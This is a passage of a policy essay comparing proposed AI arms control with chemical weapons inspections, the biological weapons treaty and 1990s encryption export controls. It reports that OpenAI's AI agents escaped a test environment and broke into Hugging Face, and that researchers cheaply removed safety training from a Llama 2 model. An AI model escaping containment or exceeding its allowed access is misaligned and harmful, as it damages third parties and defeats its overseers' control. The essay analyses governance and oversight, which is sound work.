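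Daley expects these measures to slow the loop but not end it. We can only guess how strong the loop would be, because no government has tried to monitor a rival's AI training. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those inspectors counted missiles, whose number and importance changed slowly, so the two sides did not have to renegotiate every year what to count.

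### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any arms control for AI. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its companies did not. They see the same pattern in Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and in the Soviet record on arms control. They also cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, because some of the equipment and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

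On verification, they argue that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that computing time, weights, talent and electricity are unsuited to inspections or ceilings. Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs could last five to ten years.

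The legal brief is a good argument against policing how people use a model, but a limit on training does not depend on use. Dodge and Hochberg's own strategy also relies on controlling chips. They cite smuggling as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, but smuggling weakens export controls too. An inspector inside Chinese data centres would probably find more diverted chips than a customs officer abroad. The other powers knew about Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty and chose not to act, so it is a poor example of failed verification. It suggests instead that detection is of little use unless governments are willing to respond.

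Their claim that China intends to cheat is harder to test, and they support it with China's trade record rather than evidence about AI. Rivals negotiating a treaty have to assume that each might cheat, which is why the MIRI draft gives both countries their own inspectors. Baker's review suggests that strong inspection systems caught the serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Inspections could still fail for AI because the tools for inspecting chips are immature.

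Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing about what the United States would give up. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would surrender the American lead, and estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Losing so short a lead would be a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe if the danger is as great as they believe, but a government that doubts the danger, or expects even six months to be decisive, has a reason to refuse.

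## Chemical industry inspections and audits of private AI companies

Governments own the nuclear weapons that treaties limit, and for years the US government also owned the country's fissile material. Companies own frontier AI, so a government that signed a treaty on it would be making commitments that private firms had to carry out. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, already works this way. It bans a class of weapons but leaves firms free to make and sell nearly all the ingredients, and international inspectors visit their factories to check compliance. Koonin argues that verification makes enforcing rules on AI fundamentally different from enforcing them on earlier dual-use technologies. The CWC is a good test of that claim because ordinary commercial equipment can be used to make chemical weapons.

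### Lists, declarations and visits

The US Office of Technology Assessment studied the treaty's likely effects on American industry in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). One of its examples is thiodiglycol, a ballpoint-ink solvent that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step. Negotiators could not ban such ingredients, so they sorted them into three lists, called schedules, by their military and peaceful uses. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, since some could switch to making weapons.

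The table shows how closely inspectors watch each group. The thresholds come from India's National Authority CWC, and the 2024 figures come from the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025).

| Group | Examples | Output that opens a plant to inspection | Visits in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard agent | Declared production sites | 11 | 21 |
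| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 200 tonnes a year | 10 | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Ingredients for drugs and pesticides | 200 tonnes a year | 137 | 8 |

The lists determine what companies report and which plants inspectors visit. The ban covers any toxic chemical made or kept as a weapon, listed or not, so a government can't avoid it by inventing a new poison.

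Because the treaty binds governments, each member has to pass laws that bind its companies. Britain passed its law in 1996. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), about 350 organisations a year report their work with certain chemicals to a national authority, which passes declarations to the OPCW. These organisations must let OPCW inspectors in. Anyone who wants to make, keep or use a Schedule 1 chemical also needs a licence, which eleven organisations received in 2025.

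On a routine visit, inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with its declaration and sometimes take samples. In India, the team leader and an official sign the preliminary findings before the team leaves, and the authorities keep the final report confidential.

The OPCW carried out five inspections in Britain in 2025, three of them at plants making unlisted organic chemicals. Sixty-six organisations had declared such production. If each had one plant and the OPCW chose at random, each plant would have about a 5 percent chance of a visit in any year and a 37 percent chance over ten years. Routine visits would therefore probably miss a short burst of illegal production, but a long-running weapons programme inside the declared industry would risk discovery.

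Any member with a serious suspicion can also demand a short-notice challenge inspection of another member. The accused government cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the visit. The government can, however, insist on managed access, which allows it to put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking whether a banned chemical is present. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing illegal is happening inside.

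No government has requested a challenge inspection since the right to do so took effect in 1997. One likely reason is that the accuser would have to reveal some of what its spies know, and a visit that found nothing would help to clear the accused. Because the right has never been used, it probably deters cheating less than negotiators hoped.

### Why chemical companies helped

The American chemical industry had once opposed this kind of treaty. After making chemical weapons in the First World War, part of it successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam changed the companies' view. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of American production capacity, began supporting a global ban.

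The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for the change. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not reduce their sales. They expected a treaty anyway and preferred to help write the inspection rules. Opposing a ban on poison gas would also have badly hurt a company's reputation.

The main worry about inspections was that they would expose industrial secrets. Producers in different countries had disagreed about them until a 1989 conference in Canberra, where they issued a joint statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reports that an Australian industry delegate called it the first statement the global industry had ever made on anything. After the conference, an industry group met negotiators regularly in Geneva. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* records that Fred Webber, head of the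 American industry association, later told the Senate that companies had helped write the inspection procedures and repeatedly tested them.

In 1991 the chemical companies asked for more inspections, proposing random visits to every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. The plants that made the listed ingredients were mostly in Western countries, so Western firms would otherwise have had most of the visits. The US government agreed at first, but had the proposal narrowed after realising that it would cover sensitive military sites. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that military secrets had been a much greater problem in the talks than trade secrets.

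Companies also had a commercial reason to want their governments in the treaty, because members may not trade Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. Webber warned in a letter, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, that American firms could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales if the United States stayed out.

### What the treaty achieved

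Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these stocks in July 2023. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports that members destroyed 74 declared weapons factories and converted another 23 to peaceful use. By August 2025, inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries. The treaty has 193 members, and only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

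Syria is the worst known failure. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by January 2016 inspectors had confirmed that all of its declared weapons were gone. But they could never confirm that the declaration was complete. They later documented many chemical attacks and identified the Syrian armed forces as the attacker in some. After the government fell in December 2024, inspectors began visiting suspected sites. In a July 2025 statement (OPCW, 2025), the agency's head said there was no doubt that the old government had continually tried, and failed, to mislead inspectors about the size of its programme. Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) records that Syria may have been required to declare at least two of the sites inspectors visited.

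The inspectors were not fooled, but they had no power to stop the attacks. Russia is another difficult case. It is a treaty member and says it has destroyed its stocks, but Britain blamed it for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Russia denies responsibility. In 2024 laboratories working for the OPCW found CS, a riot control agent, in samples that Ukraine had collected after an incident on its territory. The treaty lets police use CS but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Laboratory tests could identify the substance but not who used it or why, which had to be established from other evidence.

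Vaynman and Volpe classed chemical technology as niche, which helps explain why countries accepted intrusive inspections. That classification is debatable, since the chemical industry had about 20,000 plants in the United States alone in 1993. If one counts the whole industry rather than the parts useful for weapons, the CWC looks like a partly successful agreement in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, and an AI treaty looks somewhat less hopeless.

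### The biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate or routine inspections. Members exchange some information voluntarily, and a government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992.

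Governments then tried to add a verification protocol, which they negotiated from 1994 to 2001 (CBW Magazine, 2024). The draft included declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry. A weapons maker can grow a large batch of bacteria from a tiny sample, so inspectors can't learn much from weighing what goes in and out. Vaccine factories and weapons factories use similar equipment, and workers can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. American drug companies also opposed routine visits because they feared exposing their proprietary strains and processes. The chemical negotiators had a technology that was easier to inspect and an industry that wanted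 the treaty, so comparing the two cases can't show which mattered more.

As in biology, a small file is enough to reproduce the whole capability of a frontier AI system. It helps that some AI companies are asking for rules, as some chemical companies did.

### The companies ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 signatures by September. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems might soon do most AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people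 to understand or control.

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the first evening, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The count used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

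Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was far too soft because it mentions "emerging risks" without saying that AI might wipe out humanity.

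In June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, which Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as AI arms control. But in February the company had dropped its own commitment to pause if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Sofi's *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". One of OpenAI's signers pointed out that an agreement among companies to slow down would raise antitrust problems, so they need a government to set a common rule.

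The chemical companies also wanted a common rule, but they had stopped making the weapons that the treaty banned, whereas AI companies would be accepting limits on their main product. The AI companies' support is therefore more striking, but also less dependable once a rule starts to cost them money. The treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members suggest one way to maintain that support, which is to make staying outside the agreement more expensive than joining.

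### Who knew about the break-in

A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own testing until days later. The public learned of OpenAI's role only when OpenAI announced it.

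Any system based on declarations has a serious problem if a company may not know what happened in its own tests. A chemical company knows whether it made ten tonnes of a solvent last year, so a false declaration is careless or dishonest. But in the days before OpenAI made the connection, it could have given inspectors an honest account of its tests that left out the most important event. Access to the records would have helped outsiders only if they had looked in the right place.

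Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause while they investigated such incidents, but that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Outsiders could not independently check how much had stopped.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), by Choussat and Khoja, proposes to fill this gap with "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier AI companies. They could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company uses its chips, but they could not change anything.

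Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown does not have to wait for secure monitoring technology. They say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so a company could give inspectors permission to read these records. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for violations, which would let them enforce fairly detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research unsupervised, a limit on further training after the main run, or a requirement that certain data centres only run finished models.

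Keeping inspectors permanently at frontier AI companies would be much easier than inspecting the chemical industry because there are so few companies. In 2024 the OPCW spent 2,223 inspector-days on all its industry visits. Twenty inspectors at each of ten AI companies, working 220 days a year, would spend 44,000 inspector-days, about twenty times as many. That is a large inspectorate but a tiny expense for the AI industry. Permanent inspectors also wouldn't have to rely on a 5 percent chance of arriving at the right time. More companies would need inspectors if better methods let smaller firms train dangerous models.

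Trade secrets are a greater difficulty. Choussat and Khoja argue that rivals can already steal most of what AI companies know, through hackers, bribed employees and staff who change jobs, so inspections would expose little more. If they are right, there is almost no trade-off between transparency and security, because neither side has much left to protect. But a spy usually gets fragments and can't be sure what is missing, whereas an inspector who reads all the code and messages would get nearly everything. The argument also depends on the companies' security staying poor, since a company that managed to keep spies out would still have to let inspectors in.

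The chemical treaty uses international civil servants instead of a rival's officials and limits what they learn. They can test a sample for a nerve agent without learning how the plant makes its pesticide. AI companies could perhaps use similar managed access for simple rules, for instance by showing inspectors how many chips each job used while hiding the code. The detailed rules that Choussat and Khoja want would require far more access, because an inspector has to look at the training data to judge whether a company is training its model in a forbidden skill.

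Audits of AI companies would also face legal obstacles. In 1993 American law required an export licence before certain foreign nationals could inspect a chemical plant, and getting one could take six months. The law implementing the treaty had to provide an exception and respect the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Letting Chinese officials read an American AI company's code would require a much broader exception.

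AI changes much faster than the treaty's lists of chemicals. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and treaty members added them to Schedule 1 only in 2019, after the Salisbury attack. Inspectors based permanently at an AI company could see new methods as they appeared, but they would still need to know what counted as a violation, which is less clear for AI research than for a nerve agent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, because most projects will do some of both. It suggests avoiding the question by requiring a company to spend, for example, a quarter of its computing power on research whose results it publishes, so that any gain in capability would also help its competitors.

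Undeclared projects caused the worst failures in Iraq and Syria, and inspectors at known AI laboratories would not find undeclared AI projects either. Choussat and Khoja would ask chip makers for complete records of production and sales, subtract the chips that known projects use, and investigate the rest using satellite images and data on electricity use. The method is sound, but small errors matter. If the records cover 10 million chips and inspectors can't trace 1 percent of them, 100,000 chips are unaccounted for, about three times as many as a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Inspectors would also need a right to visit suspicious sites, and governments would have to use it, which they have not done with challenge inspections.

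Choussat and Khoja argue persuasively that human inspectors could verify many limits without new technology. Their claim that only political will is missing is less convincing, since governments are unwilling partly because of how much the inspectors would see.

### What an outside evaluator can establish

Inspectors who check conduct need to find out what a company did, such as how many chips it used and what it used them for. Judging whether its models are safe is much harder. OPCW laboratories can test for sarin, but nobody has a comparable test for a model's intentions. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, a Google DeepMind employee who signed the July statement wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters".

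Outsiders also depend on what a company chooses to tell them. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to pause development at a defined "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

Access to the company's records would help settle a dispute like that one. Anthropic's safety policy already provides for outside experts to review high-risk cases, as Sofi notes, but the policy is voluntary and the company can change it. Even experts who saw everything would have to judge for themselves how a model might behave in future.

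The lack of a reliable test is a problem for the AI Futures Project's most ambitious plan. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government could then set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. Three companies at that limit would together run about a 30 percent risk over a year, if the risks were independent. The AI Futures Project calls the figure enormously high, and compares it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but proposes the limit because it expects an unregulated race to be even more dangerous. It is hard to see how assessors could tell a monthly risk of 1 percent from one of 3 percent, or resist companies pressing for the lower number. Auditors could check compliance with a rule on how companies use their chips, although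 such a rule would be cruder.

### Who decides on a release

Even a good audit changes little if the company can ignore it. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. In both cases one person makes a decision that could affect millions, although the harm from releasing a model is indirect and comes later, when people misuse it. Gibbons thinks the analogy is useful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving individuals so much responsibility. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

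A similar rule for AI would require someone outside the company to approve a release. According to Just Security, the state laws in California and New York make developers disclose what their models can do but don't let regulators stop a release, although the federal government has used export controls to make one company withdraw models. Outside approval would also come too late for dangers that arise inside the company before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

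Douglas Shaw, Stephen Herzog and William Potter, who study non-proliferation, go further in *Arms Control Today* and treat AI laboratories as powerful actors in their own right. They argue that arms control has to involve companies as well as their governments, because a company's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which the three wrote with two others, explains that companies usually discover a dangerous capability long before governments do, but that it takes weapons experts to judge whether it creates a real threat. The paper proposes a standing forum in which companies and weapons experts decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. More than 100 experts, including people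 from AI companies, began working on this at Asilomar in California in April 2026.

The OPCW already has much of the expertise on chemical weapons that such a forum would need. Sofi notes that Anthropic has advertised for a specialist to test whether its models could help someone make chemical weapons, and that OpenAI reportedly did the same for chemical and biological risks. But the OPCW can't require either company to share its test results or consult the OPCW before releasing a model. Its powers over chemical plants come from national laws, and no country has passed a law giving it similar access to AI companies.

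## Encryption export controls: AI as software

Unlike a chemical plant, which inspectors can visit, a finished AI model is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate. The United States has already tried to stop one kind of software from spreading. For decades it classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, as a munition. In the 1990s it fought companies, academics and hobbyists over who could send it abroad, and by 2000 it had abandoned most of the controls. Anyone who hopes to contain AI model weights has to explain why they would be easier to control than encryption was.

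### Encryption as a munition

Before the 1970s hardly anyone outside governments needed serious encryption, and two people who wanted to use it had to agree on a secret key first. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that removed this step. Each user has two linked keys, as Kehl, Wilson and Bankston explain in *Doomed to Repeat History* (2015). Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key can unscramble it. This let strangers exchange secrets over an ordinary network, which online shops and banks later depended on.

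The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, saw this as a threat. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that the agency tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research, then told an engineers' association that a planned symposium would break arms export rules. After bad press and hearings in Congress, the NSA began talking to academics in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review of research. Vermeer credits this agreement for the controls' early success and partly blames their later failure on its collapse.

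The State Department usually refused to license exports of software with keys longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The table is based on a hypothetical machine that tests a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
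| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

American companies could therefore export mainly products whose encryption the NSA could break. Microsoft, Apple and Lotus made separate "export-grade" versions of their products with weak encryption or none. Smaller firms often couldn't afford to make two versions, so some Americans also got the weak one.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption. People uploaded it only to American sites, but copies soon reached users abroad. The government treated posting software on the internet as an export, so the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations. It dropped the case after three years.

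The rules could also treat the same code differently in print and on disk. In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked whether he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk containing the encryption programs printed in it. The State Department cleared the book but classed the disk as a munition.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, which took up less than four printed pages. He wanted to publish it with a paper and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, although it later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge agreed that his program was speech protected by the First Amendment.

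In November 1996 the government moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The White House (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the market to the American economy. The change was smaller than it looked, because *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) let officials refuse a licence even if foreign companies already sold a comparable product, and gave the Justice Department a vote on disputed cases. Clinton also declared that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveyed, which was the point in dispute in Bernstein's case.

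Bernstein also sued over the new rules, and in May 1999 he won on appeal by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned that programmers write source code in a language people can read, and a separate program then translates it into machine instructions. Cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government could not require them to get a licence before publishing when officials had unlimited discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely and did not have to answer to a court.

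The government objected that a graph can't run a computer. Fletcher replied that a text keeps its protection even if it also does something, but stressed that the ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. Judge Nelson argued in dissent that hardly anyone downloads an encryption program to read it, and that because most people want it to encrypt their messages, exporting it is more like supplying a tool than making a speech.

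The courts never finally resolved the dispute. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, the government loosened its rules again, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2003.

By then most of the controls had gone. The government had freed products with 56-bit keys in 1998 and announced a much broader loosening in September 1999. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in almost every country, usually after a technical review. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, were still banned. Someone who published free source code only had to send the bureau a copy or the web address. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting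 it to a banned country.

### Why the controls failed

The spread of PGP showed that export controls could do little to stop people from copying software abroad. A customs officer can stop a crate of rifles, but PGP left the country over a network, unseen by customs, and the sender still had a copy. Stopping further copies would have meant monitoring every network connection out of the country.

The knowledge needed to write encryption software was also public. Diffie and Hellman had published their method, and the government never had firm legal grounds to stop printed books. A programmer abroad who could not buy an American product could write a similar one on an ordinary computer. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1999 survey by George Washington University that found more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries making or distributing encryption products, which were on average about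 as good as American ones. American companies that were refused export licences were increasingly losing sales to these competitors.

Meanwhile, commerce came to depend on encryption, because customers would not type a card number into a website if criminals could intercept it. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost American industry between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The institute opposed the controls and its range is wide, so the estimate is better evidence of the political pressure to lift them than of the damage they did. A bill to lift most of the controls eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives.

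In 1993 the government proposed a compromise that would let people use strong encryption while the police kept access. The Clipper Chip would go into telephones and other devices, and the government would hold a copy of each chip's key. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the design the next year. Officials then offered to let companies export stronger products if they arranged for someone to keep spare keys, but industry and privacy groups opposed that as well.

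Kehl and colleagues, writing for New America's Open Technology Institute, which supports strong encryption, see little evidence that the controls achieved their aims. Vermeer thinks the controls very likely did limit the global spread of strong encryption. But the people with the strongest motives to get it still could, and they were probably the ones the NSA worried about most. Officials had wanted to delay the spread, so the policy may have been worth something to them. Outsiders can't measure how much, because they don't know which messages the agencies read as a result.

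The harm to security is easier to trace. In 2015 researchers discovered that they could make many browsers and websites fall back on the old export-grade encryption, which by then took only hours to crack. They called the attack FREAK. The controls had ended fifteen years earlier, but much software still included the weak option. Vermeer also links the practice of weakening encryption for export to a flaw found in 2023 in a radio standard that police forces use.

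### Defining dangerous software

In December 2013 governments tried to control exports of spyware, which was much harder to define than encryption. They acted through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 41 countries at the time coordinated their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its members wanted to restrict sales by companies such as Gamma Group and Italy's Hacking Team, which had been supplying spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

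The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and either to extract or change data or to make a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, partly because doing so might have made it illegal to carry an infected laptop across a border.

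Security researchers objected that this described much of their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to run outside instructions. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks with tools that deliver exploits undetected. A researcher in California who explained a flaw in detail to a software maker in Germany might have been exporting controlled technology.

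The US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Later that year Hewlett-Packard found Japan's export rules too complicated and withdrew from a contest there in which researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. The United States dropped its proposal and reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and narrowed the control on software. The United States published its own version of the rules in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

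These exemptions depend on why someone is sharing the technology. Emailing an exploit to the company that must fix the flaw counts as disclosure, but selling it in a spyware package does not. It would be much harder to exempt an AI model in this way. A model that can find software flaws can help the maker fix them or help a criminal exploit them, and anyone who receives its weights can use it for either purpose. A government could restrict every model with this skill, but defenders would lose access too. It could instead license particular recipients, but that would work only as long as none of them passed on the weights.

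### Thirteen minutes

The weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A 10-gigabit link, which is common in data centres, carries 10^10 bits a second. The copying time is

8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. A home connection at 100 megabits a second would need about 22 hours.

A company can slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, the same file would take more than nine days to leave, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic began using limits of this kind in 2025, but they don't help once a copy of the file is somewhere else.

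In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to take the file down, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. A developer has the same problem if it releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and later discovers that the model is dangerous. It can publish a safer version but cannot make people install it.

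Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, by training it further. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model of Meta's Llama 2 family, using one graphics processor and less than $200. A company that serves its model from its own computers can respond to misuse by closing an account or adding a filter, but neither measure affects someone who runs the weights on their own machine.

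American law might protect publishing weights less than publishing source code. Fletcher relied on the fact that programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of learned numbers that way, so weights look more like the functional tool in Nelson's dissent. A publisher could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that releasing them is part of scientific communication. It is hard to predict which view a court would take.

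In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from China and trail the best closed models by some months. In a June interview, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Sebastian Mallaby put China eight months behind the United States and said the gap could grow to 12 or 15. His figures were not measurements, and they referred to Chinese developers in general, but they give a rough idea of how long a new capability stays in the hands of a few companies.

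Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was thinking of Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed the US government in April 2026. He expects a Chinese developer to match it and, if current habits continue, to release the weights to everyone, including criminals. A Chinese model would match Mythos in December 2026 if the lag is eight months, or in July 2027 if it is 15. Mallaby's claim that such a release could bring down modern capitalism is probably too strong, since defenders would have had the same months to prepare. But he is right that a lead over China would not solve this problem, because even if the United States stayed eight months ahead indefinitely, every capability would still become public eight months later.

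### Costly to make, cheap to copy

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as possible models for governing AI. Three characteristics in that comparison matter most here.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
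| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Encryption is the only one of the four without controllable physical assets, and Vermeer calls its history a cautionary tale. Vermeer finds that effective regimes have mostly concentrated on physical assets, although governments also protect secrets and other intangible things. Even the United States, which closely guards its knowledge of bomb design, puts most of its non-proliferation effort into materials, tests and missiles. Vermeer therefore warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

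The warning applies to existing weights, not to making new ones, because frontier AI, like nuclear technology, has high barriers to entry. Zimmermann could write PGP on a personal computer, and anyone who understood the published mathematics could write something similar. Producing a frontier model takes more than understanding how it works, because it also requires a very expensive training run on thousands of chips. In the 1990s a foreign competitor could replace a withheld American encryption product fairly quickly, but today only a few organisations could replace a withheld frontier model, and governments know who most of them are.

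Mallaby also points to the visible training clusters when people tell him that governments can't regulate software because it crosses borders invisibly. He wants a federal agency to test every frontier model before release, much as the FDA tests drugs, and thinks the main obstacle has been a lack of political will.

A stolen or published model also needs more hardware than an encryption program does. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them just to hold its weights, and in practice probably two standard servers with eight chips each. A criminal gang or a small state could afford that, but it could not run thousands of copies at once or serve millions of users. Hardware therefore limits the scale of misuse more than it limits who can misuse a model. This limit matters a lot for a fraud that needs millions of conversations, but very little if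 a few good answers would help someone build a weapon.

The harms also differ. When encryption spread, intelligence agencies lost access to some messages, but hundreds of millions of people could bank and shop safely. Most people now regard the failure of the controls as a good thing, but that is weak evidence that the spread of a dangerous AI model would also turn out well. Vermeer judges that the national security risks of encryption were probably smaller than the risks people are considering for AI.

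The politics of encryption controls may be the part of their history that applies best to AI. Opponents of the controls won partly because the government had set national security against the economy, and Vermeer advises policymakers not to repeat this. Horowitz and Kahn write in AI Frontiers that companies have a commercial incentive to make trained models widely available. A rule that stopped businesses from using good open-weight models would soon have many opponents, as the limits on key length did.

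### Preparing for the spread

If governments can't keep software from spreading, they can try to make its misuse less harmful. Software companies have done this for decades by sending out security updates. Many also follow coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing the details. Applying the same approach to AI would mean giving defenders early access to new models, protecting researchers who report flaws in them, and funding repairs to the systems attackers are most likely to target.

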